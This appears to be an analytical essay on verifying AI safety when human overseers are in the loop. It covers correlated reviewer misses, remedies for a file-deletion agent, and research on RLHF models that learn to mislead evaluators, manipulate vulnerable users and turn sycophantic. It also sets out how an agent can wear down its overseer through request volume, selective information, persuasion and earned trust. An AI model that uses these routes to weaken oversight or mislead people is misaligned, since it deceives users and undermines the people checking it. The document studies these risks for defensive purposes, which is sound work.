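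A second reviewer seems to offer an easy improvement. If two engineers each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, both miss only 0.25%. But if they work the same shifts and get tired on the same days, the figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%,

almost seven times as high. More generally, if the two reviewers always have the same miss rate but that rate varies, the chance that both miss a request is the square of the average rate plus its variance. Ruchkin and colleagues likewise warn against treating assumptions as independent when they can fail for the same reason. The error is dangerous when a safety argument needs only one of two people to be attentive. If it needs both, a shared cause makes the product of the two probabilities too pessimistic.

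Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, examine the most widely used formula, from a 1983 handbook. If k is the chance of an error on its own and a is the degree of dependence, the chance of an error after an earlier one is

a + (1 − a)k.

With k at 5%, the handbook's five levels give:

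| Dependence | a | Second error, given the first | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | 5% | 9.8% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | 50% | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The two tired engineers fall between moderate and high. However, the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of a, and analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated a from student operators' errors on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on one or two cases in which the same student failed at both actions, so the estimates are very uncertain. They also concern one person's successive errors, which may differ from the errors of two reviewers.

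In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter, either alone or as the first or second member of a two-person team. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Teams whose members could not see each other's results found 71%, more than the 64% expected if two people each had the solo detection rate and their misses were independent. But the members of these teams also did better individually than people working alone, and the same calculation with their own rates gives about 73%.

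Independence was therefore a good approximation in this experiment, although the conditions favoured it. The team members believed they were working together, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. They had no shared shift or workload that could have made them tired on the same day.

In a second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but teams still found more targets than individuals. Cymek also cites less encouraging research on people who monitor automation at the same time. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals, and in one study of a simulated chemical plant, each person checked so much less that the pair checked no more than one person alone. A company that uses two reviewers should therefore hide the first answer from the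 second reviewer, schedule them at different times, and measure how often both miss the same planted request.

### What the remedies cost

Reviewing everything more carefully takes a lot of time, and Ciliberto and colleagues point out that requiring approval for every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating work to an agent. Other remedies reduce how many decisions depend on the overseer or how much harm a wrong decision causes. The table shows illustrative effects of four of them on the earlier example, in which five of 10,000 requests lead to harmful deletions.

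| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker assumption: software rejects requests for files opened in the past six months | If this removes 80 of the 100 harmful requests, losses fall from 5 to 1 | Useless files that someone opened recently stay on the disk |
| Safe default: silence counts as refusal | Still 5 losses, but prevents about 5 more if 5% of requests go unanswered | About 495 welcome deletions have to wait |
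| Reversible action: thirty-day recycle bin | If people notice 95% of losses in time, permanent losses fall from 5 to 0.25 | Storage, and sensitive data stays available for longer |
| Limit on requests per day | If the miss rate falls from 5% to 2%, losses fall from 5 to 2 | The work takes longer |

A daily limit helps only if it makes the engineer more careful or reduces the total number of requests. Otherwise it spreads the same five losses over more days. A safe default doesn't correct a wrong approval.

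The recycle bin is probably the best safeguard to add first for the deletion agent. It protects against mistakes by careless, tired or deceived engineers, and gives the company time to act on a late warning. But some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Ciliberto and colleagues note that compensation cannot undo every harm, and therefore want to prevent forbidden actions before they happen. For irreversible actions, a company needs stricter software limits or must not leave the decision to the agent.

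Combining remedies raises the problem of independence again. If the six-month rule and the recycle bin worked independently, the expected number of permanent losses would fall to 1 × 0.05, or 0.05. But the harmful requests that pass the six-month rule concern files that people rarely open, and nobody is likely to miss such a file within thirty days. If each file is needed on a single random day of the year, the chance that someone looks for it in time is about 8%. The expected number of permanent losses is then 0.92, about 18 times the figure calculated under independence.

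## When the agent changes the people the proof describes

An overseer's miss rate depends on both the overseer and the agent whose requests they read. Let q(π) be the engineer's miss rate when agent π sends the requests. A company can measure q(π₀) for its current agent, but a proof about the next agent, π₁, requires q(π₁). Suppose a test shows that the engineer misses only 2% of harmful requests when they get 20 requests a day. That result encourages the company to install a faster agent that sends 200 a day, so the 2% figure, though correct when measured, is now out of date.

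Conformal prediction has the same problem when a car drives more boldly because of a new margin, and it is also why Carey and Everitt require the agent's own policy to ensure vigilance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a version that affects driving simulators. A developer who wants to replace billions of test miles with simulated ones has to check the simulator first:

1. The developer tries driving policy π on real roads and in the simulator. The two accident probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.
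2. The developer replaces π with a new policy, π′. With probability 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, π′ makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident.
3. Because π never made this manoeuvre, the simulator may not include drivers' reactions to it, and then it predicts no accident.

The simulator's error is now ten times the tolerance, and the earlier check does not reveal it. If these are probabilities per hour of driving, a test fleet would need about 100 million hours on real roads, or 3 billion miles at 30 mph, to encounter the manoeuvre once on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

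Their argument shows that a check can fail to carry over to a new policy, but not that it always does. Suppose the engineer's answer depends only on the request in front of them, including its wording, and the new agent sends each kind of request at most c times as often as the old one did. The rate of harmful approvals can then rise by at most a factor of c. If the old agent caused 5 harmful deletions per 10,000 requests and c is 3, the new agent causes at most 15 per 10,000. The odd manoeuvre violates the second condition because its rate under the old policy was zero, and no multiple of zero is large enough. The first condition is harder to meet, because an overseer's answer also depends on how many requests came before and how they turned out.

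People can also change while the agent stays the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without trouble. This record may stop being good evidence of its safety if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

### How an agent can affect its overseer

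An agent can change its overseer's decisions in at least four ways, and it can do so without anyone having designed it to:

| Route | Effect on the overseer | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of requests | Less time and attention for each one | Software caps the number per day |
| Selective information | Sound judgement based on incomplete facts | Software adds the file's contents and access log to every request |
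| Persuasion | A weak case looks strong | Software removes free text |
| Earned trust | Checking seems unnecessary | The company plants harmful requests |

The first three limits can be part of the gate, so a verifier can prove that the software enforces them. However, they can conflict with other safeguards. The engineer is better informed when the agent explains its reasons, but the explanation also gives the agent a chance to persuade them.

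Earned trust is harder to limit because an agent gains it by working well. Suppose it takes one minute to read a request carefully, and a harmful deletion costs 100 minutes of repairs. Reading is worthwhile while the chance of harm is above 1%. If the engineer starts out treating every possible rate of harmful requests as equally likely, then after n harmless requests they should estimate the chance that the next one is harmful at

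1/(n + 2).

After 99 harmless requests, the estimated chance that the next one is harmful is below 1%, and it makes sense for the engineer to stop reading them. Their miss rate then rises to 100%, even if they caught every harmful request in the first week. Planting harmful requests can prevent this. If 2% of requests are planted, and missing one has the same consequences for the engineer as missing a real one, reading remains worthwhile however well the agent behaves.

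### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process can favour wrong outputs that look right to people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people who judged answers about long passages and 10 students who judged programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers compared how often they approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF:

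| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators spent at least as much time on them, so less effort does not explain the result. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests.

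Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The reward could therefore depend on how convincing an answer sounded, but hardly on whether it was correct.

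The three researchers reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. In their rerun of the original set-up, which cut the passages short, accuracy had fallen slightly as the reward rose. That no longer happened, and they attribute the difference to the restored text. However, when they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation.

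They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. The programming result may also be more reliable. The software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect. They write this in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a response from the original researchers.

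In their response, Wen and colleagues defend the set-up by arguing that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to check it. The set-up describes careful training poorly, but it fits an engineer who sees only a file's label. An agent that learns from that engineer's approvals gets no reward for being right about what the file contains. A company that trains on approvals should therefore collect them from people who have opened the files.

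Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they consider the risk greater when the feedback comes from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to it, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a test of such an agent on 50 randomly chosen people would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable person. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how many real people are vulnerable.

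A milder case reached the public on 25 April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

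*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the preference data and shows how training can magnify a small bias. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, with a penalty τ for moving away from the original model. The trained model then gives answer y with a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(reward of y / τ).

Suppose the original model gives a flattering answer and an accurate one equally often, and people prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Under the usual model of pairwise preferences, the flattering answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With τ at 0.1, the formula implies that the trained model gives the flattering answer 98% of the time, though real training is less exact. The evaluators are no more biased than before, but they now see almost only the answers they are biased towards. The paper derives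 a correction to the reward and proves it optimal, but its experiments test only the amplification.

### Verifying the person and the agent together

A proof can include people's responses to the agent in its model. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats the person and the AI system as one feedback system. Its state consists of the outside world, the AI's internal representation of the situation, and the person's beliefs and intentions. An action by either party can change all three.

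The designer specifies which states count as failures and which actions the person might take in each situation. A state is safe if the AI has a strategy that avoids failure forever, whatever allowed actions the person takes, so the AI must look ahead. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The safe answer is to tell the child to use a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

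Bajcsy and Fisac enforce this with a safety filter, similar to the shields and fallback manoeuvres for cars. A monitor checks whether a fallback policy could still avoid failure after the AI's proposed action. The filter replaces the action if the fallback policy could not.

The proof assumes that the system starts in a state from which the fallback policy works, that the monitor is accurate, and that the person stays within the allowed actions. Under these assumptions, the system never enters a state that the AI classifies as a possible failure, whatever policy is behind the filter.

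For the deletion agent, suppose the only relevant part of the engineer's state is how many requests they have read today. In the model, the engineer can approve a harmful request only after reading 20. The fallback policy is to send nothing more until morning. The monitor then lets 20 requests through and blocks the next one, since the engineer might wrongly approve it. The limit follows from the model of the engineer and applies to every agent the company might install.

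Because of that generality, the list of allowed human actions has to include whatever the engineer might do in response to anything the filter lets through. If agents may write free text, this includes what the engineer might do after reading the most persuasive request any agent could write. If the designer cannot rule out a wrong approval in that case, the list must allow one from the first request, and the filter then blocks everything. With a fixed form and a daily cap, the company has far fewer situations to test, and the results are more likely to remain valid for the next agent.

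Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that language models could help predict what people might do, for example by generating many hypothetical responses. But like the campus recordings of traffic, a sample of responses doesn't bound what people might do, and simulated people may not behave like real ones. The theorem also covers only failures that the AI detects, and a chatbot may not detect that it has hurt someone.

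The paper acknowledges that learned components will probably limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out rare disasters. It also warns that someone could manipulate people by misusing better models of how they respond.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs of this kind to powerful AI systems in general. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. They argue that tests alone cannot support strong claims, because a dangerous system may behave well in every test.

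The main objection concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about starting conditions would be very hard to get. The objection seems at least as strong when the model has to describe people. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

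One reply is that the model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier then checks that the system is safe for each behaviour in the set. The set can be very broad and still support a valid proof, as long as it includes everything people actually do.

This works well for a narrow task such as deleting files through a fixed form. If the model allows the engineer to approve anything, G₂ cannot be proved. But with a limit of 10 GB a day and the thirty-day recycle bin, a verifier can still prove that the company permanently loses at most 10 GB a day, and nothing in the first thirty days. This guarantee doesn't depend on whether the engineer pays attention or how the agent words its requests.

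The reply is much less useful for an open-ended task, such as advising staff on any question they ask. If employees might do anything after reading an answer, almost any answer could be followed by a disaster, and only an assistant that never answers can be proved safe. To allow useful answers, the designer has to assume that people won't react in certain ways, for instance that nobody will follow advice they know to be dangerous. The proof then depends on a claim about psychology that has to hold for every employee and everything the assistant might write.

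Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the file form, planted requests can provide evidence about ε. For the assistant, ε would have to cover conversations unlike any the company has tested, and a more persuasive system would differ most from the old one in those conversations.

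Their argument from capability has a similar problem. They reason that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a system trying to mislead an employee needs only one approach that works, while a verifier has to cover every approach.

Another reply is that the method is worthwhile even if it works only in narrow domains. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* makes this case for cars that follow Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The article originally stated that such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After a commenter objected that pedestrians do not follow the rules the proof assumes, the author narrowed the claim to accidents that the cars cause. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who believes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved",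 suggested adding "modulo assumptions" to the name and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions.

For file deletion, the reply is convincing if the designer limits the agent's contact with people as well as its powers. An agent that can delete only 10 GB a day but can send any message to any employee might persuade someone with wider access to delete more. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start. A fixed form applies this principle to the part of the system that includes the engineer.

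The general assistant has no such form. Another commenter on Dickson's article explains that, even with software alone, a developer can prove that a program behaves as specified, but not that its harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. An employee's reaction to advice is even harder to verify, because people have no source code to analyze. A company could split the assistant into narrow services, such as looking up holiday rules or booking rooms, and verify each one. But people want a general assistant largely for the questions that fit none of these services. Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. If companies deploy the general assistant anyway, they can still prove that it cannot delete files or send money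 by itself, but not that an employee won't do so on its advice.
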